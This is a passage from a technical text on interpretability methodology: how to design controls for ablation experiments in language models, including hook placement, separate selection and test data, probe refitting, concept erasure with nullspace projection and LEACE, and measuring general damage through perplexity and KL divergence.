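### Misplaced hooks, floors and ceilings

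A control doesn't help if the ablation removes the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in an existing program for removing attention heads from GPT-2 small. The program used a hook, a piece of code that changes a network's values at a chosen point in the forward pass. Each layer of this model has 12 heads. The layer places their outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream. The hook came after this matrix, so it zeroed one twelfth of the mixed result instead of the output of one head.

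Suppose two heads have one output each, a and b, and a projection turns them into a + b and a − b. Zeroing the first number after the projection removes half of what each head contributes, so neither head is fully removed. To remove the first head, the experimenter has to set a to zero before the projection, which leaves b and −b.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, on a task where the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. The wrong version runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking. A simple safeguard is to check, on a small model, that the hook changes only the intended values and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

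The same experiments show how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. When accuracy is near 100%, the model can become much less confident without changing its answers, and when accuracy is 0%, it can't fall whatever the experimenter removes. A task the model always fails is a particularly bad control, because any set of units that damages copying will then look specific to copying. Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer for all later comparisons because it can still change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition.

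### Selecting and testing on separate data

Choosing units and measuring their importance on the same sentences exaggerates the drop. Suppose that none of the 768 units in a layer matters for agreement. The experimenter removes each one in turn and tests the model on 400 sentences. Each removal changes about 16 answers at random, and each change is equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, so the net change has a standard deviation of 4 answers, or 1 percentage point. By luck alone, the removal that hurts most will lower accuracy by about 3.2 points, and the ten that hurt most will lower it by an average of about 2.6 points each. On new sentences, removing any one of those ten units will, on average, leave accuracy unchanged.

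Comparison with random sets doesn't reveal this error if the experimenter tests them on the original 400 sentences. The single-unit drops in the random sets would average close to zero, so no random set of ten would come near 2.6, and the p-value would be as small as the number of sets allows. The formula for p is valid only if the selected set is interchangeable with the random ones when the concept is absent, and selecting units on the test data violates that condition. The bias is smaller when the ranking comes from probe weights instead of measured damage, but it can still arise if the probe was trained on the test sentences.

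The remedy is to rank the units on one set of examples and measure the drop on another. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying problems and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.03 nats for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had an average drop as large as the selected heads', so p = 1/1,001. Because these figures average single removals, they don't show the effect of removing all five heads at once, which could be much worse if the heads compensate for one another.

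Zhao and colleagues likewise selected neurons on recordings of some participants and tested them on others. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses three stages. The first ranks 784 heads by where they attend, the second ablates the top 32 on one set of prompts and keeps eight, and the third tests those eight on 256 new prompts. The researchers matched each of the eight with a control head from the same layer with a similar output size, without looking at what removing the control would do.

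### Other tasks and other concepts

If removing the selected heads harms copying more than removing random heads does, the selected heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for everything else. Four of Huang's five were in the first two layers, which most later computation depends on. Huang therefore removed the same heads while the model did addition, and subtracted that effect from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with p = 0.078, meaning that 77 of the 1,000 random sets produced a difference at least as large. In a larger run, planned in advance with 500 problems per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is therefore weak, though it doesn't show that they are general-purpose either. The comparison is also rough, because the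 model can't do addition and has nearly mastered copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, heads selected in the same way passed the test (p = 0.001).

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani asked the same question more broadly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They scored each model's units on 1,000 examples of each task, using two attribution methods called EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They built circuits once from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once from single MLP neurons.

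They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As controls, they zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks and a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, or the same number of neurons. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five.

| Units and method | Extra loss over random control, share of original accuracy | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean | Share of an example's units in the task circuit |
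|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 11% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 50% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |

The first row shows why beating a random control is not enough to establish that a circuit is specific to its task. Removing a task's circuit did far more damage than removing random components, but removing another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The random control was also less reliable in the two Gemma models. Each has 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit included more than 20 of them, so too few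 remained for a control with the same composition.

Neuron circuits were much more specific under both zero and mean replacement. But only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a given example belonged to the task's circuit, and the rest varied from one example to the next. Removing the same set of neurons for every input may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for any particular input.

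The clearest case is indirect object identification, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. On the same task, Li and Subramani zeroed the 256 sparse autoencoder features common to most examples in Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead zeroed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from sentence to sentence. A flat accuracy curve can therefore mean that the ability is redundant or that it depends on different units for different inputs.

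Tests on other tasks need to run in both directions, for the reason that led Teuber to propose the double dissociation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) reports that masking the neurons selected on ARC, a set of science questions, hurt GPT-OSS on both ARC and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, while masking the GSM8K neurons had little effect on ARC. This is only a single dissociation, so GSM8K may simply be easier to disrupt. Han and colleagues provide better evidence of separate abilities, because ablating each of their neuron sets spared the other domains. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check with the speaker's gender. Zeroing the cognitive-impairment neurons left the models' answers about gender unchanged, but zeroing neurons selected for gender strongly affected them.

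### Two answers on one board

Tasks differ in their prompts, baselines and difficulty, and any of these differences can make one task more fragile than another. A tighter control compares two answers to the same input. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did this in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, using a small transformer they had trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. They found 91 neurons in its last MLP block that each fire when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Ten of the 81 cells have two such neurons, and the others have one.

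The experiment used 1,000 new boards on which at least two cells were ready to fill in, and mean-ablated only the one or two neurons for the cell that the model was about to choose. The score (logit) of the correct move in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The score of the correct move in another ready cell rose by 0.66. Both cells were measured in the same forward pass, so the input, the size of the edit and the layer were identical. General damage to the model would have affected both cells.

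They also tested three attention heads that lower the scores of illegal moves in particular rows, columns or boxes. Mean-ablating a head raised those scores by 0.94 to 1.69 in its own region and lowered them by 0.11 to 0.22 in another region of the same type.

The Sudoku neurons are specific to a cell, but not to a digit. Each raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, and the correct digit was already ahead of the other eight before the last MLP block in 98.8% of cases. The neuron signals that the cell is ready to be filled, and the earlier layers determine the digit. Another cell on the board was the right control for testing whether a neuron is specific to its cell, but testing whether it stores the digit would require comparing digits within that cell.

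A sentence with two subjects can serve as a control for grammatical number. In "the keys that the man likes are", removing the units that carry the number of "keys" should make the model worse at predicting "are" but not "likes". If it gets worse at both verbs, the units may track number in general, or the removal may have damaged the model's grammar as a whole.

### A specific effect without a loss of information

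Even units that pass all these controls may not be where the information is. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, zeroing the four sets of neurons with the largest effects had more effect than zeroing random or equally active sets, and it didn't disrupt judgements of gender. But most of the effect was a constant shift in every recording's score, of the kind that zeroing causes in a linear probe. This shift accounted for 61–91% of the mean squared change. The AUROC hardly changed for two of the sets and fell by 0.04 and 0.06 for the others, so the models still ranked impaired speakers above healthy ones almost as well as before.

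The researchers also trained linear probes to detect impairment from the intact models' activations. Probes on the selected neurons reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, while the models' own answers reached only 0.67 to 0.84. Probes on random sets of the same number of neurons did about as well as those on the selected neurons.

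## Whether the information is gone: refitted probes, erasure and retraining

When other neurons also carry the information, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, it can survive an ablation even if a frozen probe's accuracy falls to chance. Refitting the probe after the ablation can show whether the information is still there.

*Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, reduces the earlier case of units 12 and 300 to its simplest form, a layer h = (y, y) in which both units hold the same value. Let y be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Zeroing the first unit gives h′ = (0, y). A probe that reads only the first unit then fails, but a new probe can still read y from the second. The old probe's AUROC can't show this, because the old probe puts no weight on the second unit, so its AUROC falls to 0.5 along with its accuracy.

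Whether the model's verbs still agree with their subjects after ablation depends on which unit the later layers read. The layer still contains the subject's number in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without that information.

### Removing one direction

Many researchers remove a direction instead of a set of units. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edit is

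h′ = h − (h·w)w.

This sets the probe's weighted sum to zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. Zeroing a single unit is the special case where w has only one non-zero entry.

Jiang tested this edit on small networks that read a sequence and give an answer after every symbol. In the Parity task, the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S₃, the network tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in after each shuffle. In Dyck, it counts the brackets still open, from 0 to 10. Jiang trained five designs (a transformer, two versions of Mamba, an LSTM and a GRU) four times on each task, which gave 60 networks. Each had four layers of 128 units.

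Removing the probe's direction almost never removed the information. In 58 of the 60 networks, a new probe fitted after the removal scored within two points of the original. In the transformers' first layer, probe accuracy on the bracket count was 100% before and after the removal. In the last layer of the Mamba networks, accuracy on Parity was 98.7% before and 98.8% after. New probes also recovered the information when Jiang removed every direction that a multiclass probe had used.

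The same edit reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third on Dyck but by at most 4.9% on Parity and S₃. Without the new probes, these results would suggest that the networks depend on the bracket count but not on the parity.

A small drop in accuracy can also come from how the experimenter converts the probe's weights. To apply a probe trained on standardised activations to raw ones, the experimenter divides each weight by the unit's standard deviation, so units that hardly vary get large weights. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but the edit changed the activations too little for this result to be informative.

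### Removing directions until no probe works

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection for cases where removing one direction isn't enough. The method trains a linear classifier, removes its direction, trains another classifier on the remaining directions, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly removed learned directions from word vectors to erase the difference between words associated with men and with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%, so the hand-chosen directions accounted for only part of the signal.

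Jiang ran the same procedure on the small networks, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions in the first layer where a probe could read the answer well. The table gives averages over four networks for some of the designs. The loss is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the removal destroyed.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe afterwards | Chance | Loss | Loss, random directions |
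|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 50% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% | 16.7% | 98% | 2% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 9.1% | 93% | 59% |
| Dyck, Mamba | 100 | 44.6% | 9.1% | 70% | 31% |

On Parity and S₃, removing the learned directions destroyed most of the ability, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on these representations, and that the near-zero drops from removing one direction were an artefact of the method.

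This conclusion is probably right, but the test is less demanding than it looks. For most of the designs, the removals on Parity and S₃ were in the last layer. In a standard design, only a normalisation step and the output layer follow. The output layer is itself a frozen linear reader of the quantity that the probes were trained to find, so once no linear probe can find that quantity, the output layer will usually fail too. A network can also fail while the information remains. The LSTM lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy on Parity, but a new probe could still read the parity correctly 86% of the time.

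In one Mamba network, by contrast, a new probe decoded parity with only 51.4% accuracy after Jiang removed 23 directions, yet the network's performance did not drop. This is surprising at a point so close to the output. Either normalisation exposed a nonlinear trace of the parity, or the probes missed something that the output layer could use. The performance loss on Parity varied widely between Mamba networks, with an average of 46% and a standard deviation of 40 points, so one case supports no general conclusion.

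The Dyck task is a better test of location, because the directions were removed from earlier layers and the rest of the network could compensate. But no Dyck network fell to chance accuracy within 100 removals, and removing 100 random directions from a layer of 128 is itself destructive. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions, where the transformers lost 83% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% when random directions were removed. The evidence from the LSTMs is weaker, since they lost 57% compared with 28%.

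Erasure was harder in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768 units per layer. Jiang fine-tuned each on Parity and Dyck and removed up to 256 directions, but only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, this removal reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia and 89% in Mamba, while removing random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. Jiang treats the larger losses as lower bounds, since complete erasure should reduce accuracy further. However, the 256 learned directions may also carry other information that the model needs.

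### Equal class means

The number of directions that nullspace projection removes is a poor measure of how widely a concept is spread. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment on gendered words and found that removing one well-chosen direction worked as well as 10 to 15 rounds of nullspace projection. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction that joins the two class means. In the two-unit example, the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so this direction weights both units equally, and removing it sets both to zero. Removing the probe's direction, (1, 0), removes only one copy of the concept.

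Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

If all classes have the same mean activation, a linear probe gives every class the same average score. With a convex loss, the probe's average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score, so the probe cannot do better than a constant prediction. If the class means differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant prediction lowers the cross-entropy loss, so some linear probe does better than any constant prediction.

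LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction estimates how far an activation lies towards one class, allowing for correlations between units, and the edit moves it back along δ by that amount. The overall mean stays the same, which makes LEACE the counterpart of mean-ablation for directions. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE and simple removal of the mean difference coincide when the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Standardising each unit separately is not enough for this, because the units can still be correlated.

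For a concept with K classes, LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions, which would be one for Parity, five for S₃ and ten for Dyck. Jiang removed 66 to 100 directions because of the procedure used, so we can't conclude from that number that parity occupied most of the layer.

The theorem also implies that mean-ablation removes all linear information about number from a layer exactly when every remaining unit has the same average activation for singular and plural subjects. The experimenter would therefore have to ablate all 1,000 of the weak units described earlier. Removing a single direction achieves the same result by changing every unit slightly.

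Removing a direction tests whether the model needs the concept, but it can't show which units hold the concept, because the edit may change all of them. Removing units tests a particular location, but it also deletes everything else those units carry.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer, then compared the damage with that from removing an equal number of random directions. In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

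Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in BERT and found that how well a probe could detect a property was unrelated to how much erasing it harmed word prediction. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information by removing 36 directions did not harm word prediction. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing 264 random directions left it at 90%.

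They also tested whether an erasure had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 74% for syntactic dependencies (the relation of each word to the word it depends on). The dependency erasure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, so it inevitably removed much else.

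Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these tests with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Each table cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the property, followed by accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
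| Dependencies | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

All three methods brought linear probes close to the accuracy of guessing the most common label, but the apparent importance of dependencies varied widely between methods. Nullspace projection lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 points, mean projection by 15 and LEACE by 7. Most of the drop under nullspace projection therefore came from damage to information other than dependencies.

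For two of the properties, removing random directions did more harm than nullspace projection. For dependencies, this was because the control removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space and so deleted everything. The more precise methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, few enough that removing as many at random did almost no harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also zeroed the same number of random units and got the same results as with random directions.

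Erasing a property from one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The edit left any nonlinear information in place and skipped the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so later layers may have recovered the property from either source. This differs from self-repair, in which other components restore the answer, because the erased property itself becomes readable again.

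Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 13B, a language model from 2023. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the second, fitted another eraser there, and repeated this through the remaining layers. Prediction loss rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.66. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between units raised it to 3.26, worse than predicting words from their frequencies alone (2.90). LLaMA clearly relied on part-of-speech information, but the estimated size of the effect depended heavily on the eraser.

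### What a linear probe misses

Suppose that after an erasure, a unit is +2 or −2 equally often for plural subjects and always 0 for singular ones. Both classes average zero, so the best linear probe under cross-entropy loss gives every sentence the same score. But a probe that squares the activation classifies every sentence correctly. Even a threshold at 1 gets 75% right, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns the loss, not the accuracy of every threshold.

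Real activations can also keep a concept in nonlinear form. After the 35 rounds of nullspace projection on gendered words, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small MLP that still recovered the gender with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear support vector machine did no better than chance, so another nonlinear probe may succeed even when one fails. In the experiment by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, a nonlinear classifier also reached 81.6% after mean projection.

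Jiang compared linear probes with small MLPs on the intact networks and found that the MLPs gained at most 0.75 points in the layers of interest. This is good evidence that a linear probe was adequate before the ablation, but much weaker evidence about what information was left afterwards, because the linear probe was already near 100% and the MLP had almost no room to improve on it.

Some researchers have tried to erase nonlinear information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in the iterative procedure with a neural network and uses its gradients to choose each edit. Earlier work with another family of nonlinear erasers found that protecting against one kind of classifier did not protect against others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a general solution is intractable unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case,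 activations could hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical probe could read.

A linear probe can also fail on a whole dataset but succeed on parts of it. Suppose a unit is +1 for plural subjects in statements and −1 for plural subjects in questions, with the signs reversed for singular subjects. If all four kinds of sentence are equally common, the unit's mean is zero for both plural and singular subjects. A linear probe trained on this unit does no better than chance if it is trained on all the sentences, but classifies every question correctly if it is trained only on questions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report a real case with chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still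 detect the tube.

He and colleagues also point out that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This score follows from the theorem, so it is not evidence that the erasure works on other data. To test that, the experimenter needs to fit the eraser on one set of sentences, train the new probe on a second and test it on a third.

### Retraining the model

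A model's later layers can adapt to an ablation, as a refitted probe can, only if the model is retrained. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested how quickly small language models recover when retrained. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names, removed the top half, and resumed training on the same task.

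The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the removal. It then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. Some of the remaining neurons began responding to place names. One that had originally responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Damascus" after two passes.

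The collapse to 0.034 is weak evidence that the removed neurons were where DistilBERT stored place names, because removing any half of a network may do similar damage. Lo and colleagues ran a random control on a different model, DistilGPT2. Its F1 score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 when they removed the place-name neurons, but from 0.443 to 0.219 when they removed random ones, so the selected neurons mattered less than average in that model.

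The recovery doesn't show that the information survived the removal either. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept again from scratch. DistilBERT's original training took three passes through the data, and after two passes of retraining its score was still slightly below the original, so relearning was not clearly faster than learning the first time. DistilGPT2 ended at 0.507, well above its score before the removal, so it learned things in retraining that it had not learned before. The recovery shows only that the remaining neurons could take over the task with training.

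Lo and colleagues also report that the concept moved from DistilBERT's last layers towards the middle ones. They measure how strongly a neuron represents a concept by ranking it against the model's other neurons, so some neurons rank highest even if none represents the concept well. Examples of the words that individual neurons respond to are better evidence of where the concept reappeared.

Retraining can also change how a model represents a concept, making an old probe less accurate without removing the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to avoid using or expressing unwanted concepts, with a reading of the model's own activations as part of the training signal. In some runs the original probe became much less accurate, but in most settings a new linear probe could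 recover the concept. In an image model, simple projection and LEACE left information that a quadratic probe could read. Fel and colleagues therefore test increasingly flexible probes before concluding that a concept is gone from a layer.

To find out whether a concept survived an ablation, an experimenter should refit the probe before retraining the model. Retraining can add evidence if it leaves out some of the concept's examples. For grammatical number, the experimenter could retrain the damaged model on sentences with regular plurals such as "keys", then test it on irregular ones such as "geese" and "criteria". The retraining sentences don't include the information that "geese" is plural, so if the model again chooses "are" after "geese", that knowledge must have survived somewhere in the network.

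## Whether the model still generates and what else it loses

An ablation that breaks the whole model also reduces its accuracy on grammatical number to chance. Suppose a model picks the right verb only half the time after an experimenter zeroes ten units. If the model can no longer finish any sentence, the drop is no evidence that those units held grammatical number. A refitted probe may even find the information intact in a layer whose output the rest of the model can no longer use. The experimenter should therefore also measure, with the same units removed, whether the model still writes ordinary text and what else it can no longer do.

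### Models that collapse after losing a few units

A model can break even when k is very small. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest sets of units whose removal breaks the model. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked the units by their average change in activation. They then zeroed the top unit, the top two and so on, until perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 units. The table gives the effect on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

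| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for the Llama 3 models. The two damaged Llama models are far above this, so they must be giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. Gemma's very high perplexity likewise reflects confident errors, and doesn't mean that it lost more information than the others. With a perplexity of 101, Qwen2.5-32B predicts text poorly, but still much better than uniform guessing would.

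Qin and colleagues describe the three units in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of 1.1 billion neurons. That total must include much more than MLP neurons, since the models Han and colleagues tested, with up to 123 billion parameters, have at most about 2.5 million MLP neurons. A more informative comparison is with random units. Zeroing up to 1,000 of them in three models with about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually.

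The damage also appears suddenly as more units are removed. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing any three of the four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to between 22.7 and 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any one of the four units is therefore enough to keep the model working. This fits redundancy better than the explanation Qin and colleagues suggest, that the units form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. In such a circuit, removing one unit would be enough to break it.

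In another experiment, Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors. Halving them raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing their signs raised it to 25.8, and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing the sign should garble any information about the input that a unit carries, yet it did far less harm than zeroing. The model therefore seems to depend mainly on the size of these activations, as with the massive activations that Sun and colleagues could safely replace with their means. Holding the seven units at their means would test this. If the model then worked normally, zeroing would have caused the collapse by removing a constant value that the model needs.

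Removing a single weight can have a similar effect. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed between one and six weights in each of five models, using positions that Yu and colleagues had found by tracing unusually large activations back to particular weights. Perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in all five. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights, which had no measurable effect. This reflects the choice of weights rather than the robustness of the models, since zeroing 11 units in one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, raised its perplexity to 401 (see the table above).

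A search for units that encode grammatical number could accidentally turn up units that the whole model depends on, such as those with massive activations. Removing three or four of these would look like removing a concept stored in only a few units.

### Why the measures disagree

Perplexity on ordinary text is the most common check for general damage. For a text of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

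where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Subramanian and colleagues also measured accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Easy (science questions, where guessing scores about 25%) and Winogrande (working out what a word refers to, where guessing scores 50%).

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
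| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

After the removal, OLMo-7B predicted text little better than uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. Phi-3-mini had a much lower perplexity but did far worse on the questions.

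Multiple-choice accuracy can stay high in a model that can no longer write, because Subramanian and colleagues counted the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. If the damage makes all four options less probable by the same factor, their order doesn't change. A constant offset in a linear probe leaves the AUROC unchanged for the same reason.

Conversely, an ablation can destroy a rare ability while barely changing perplexity, because perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and an ablation makes those answers about 150 times less probable. The loss on these tokens rises by 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.005, and perplexity goes from 10 to 10.05. The model would still write fluently but could no longer do arithmetic. In a real example, the text that Han and colleagues generated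 without the physical-reasoning neurons was grammatical, but its conclusions were wrong.

Benchmarks on unrelated tasks can detect such losses, but only for the abilities they cover, and the result depends on how the experimenter scores them. After the removals by Qin and colleagues, three models with about 70 billion parameters scored 0% on seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The models had to write their answers, and in the published samples two of them answered simple questions with rows of backslashes, while the third produced a jumble of symbols and Chinese characters. Mistral-7B had also collapsed, but it scored 25.6% on ARC-Easy, which is about chance, because the scoring method always picked an option for it.

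Lenient scoring can miss damage. Qin and colleagues counted a response to a mathematics problem as a success if it contained at least two of six signs of reasoning, such as an arithmetic symbol or the word "therefore". They counted a response to a programming problem as a success if it contained any code. These criteria can detect output that has collapsed into backslashes, but a model that wrote confident, wrong solutions would pass.

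A more sensitive check compares the intact model's next-token probabilities, P, with the damaged model's, Q. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)],

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree completely. Qin and colleagues give an example of what it can detect, using a question about the capital of France. After they zeroed one critical unit in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the token "Paris" had a probability of 0.74. After two, its probability was 0.46, and it was still the most likely token. After three, its probability was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely. Accuracy would register no change until the third removal, whereas the divergence between the one-unit and two-unit versions is already at least 0.16 nats. However, the divergence also rises if a model merely starts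 to prefer "sofa" to "couch", so it measures change and not harm.

Repetition and gibberish are immediately obvious in free-form samples, but the experimenter needs samples from the intact model for comparison. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", the intact Llama-3.3-70B generated a comment that most people could solve the problem easily, without giving the answer. The same response after an ablation would not be a sign of damage. A handful of samples is also too few to estimate how often a failure occurs.

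### Damage that appears only in long outputs

Perplexity also doesn't measure how errors build up when the model generates its own text, where each mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. It is computed with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding text at every step, so a mistake on one token can't affect the next.

Suppose an ablation gives the model a 1% chance at each token of making an error it can't recover from. A ten-token answer would avoid such errors 90% of the time, but a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time. A benchmark with short answers would therefore show a small loss even though almost every long piece of reasoning would fail. Qin and colleagues allowed at most 50 new tokens on some benchmarks and 512 on others. Those limits were enough for their purpose, because the models failed immediately, but too short to reveal damage that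 builds up over several thousand tokens.

An experimenter can look for such damage by having the intact and ablated models write long answers to the same prompts, then counting errors and repetitions separately for the beginning, middle and end. If the ablated model makes more agreement errors throughout, the removal probably affected grammatical number. If its agreement is normal at first and gets worse along with everything else, the cause is more likely accumulated general damage.

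### Shared neurons in Pythia-160M

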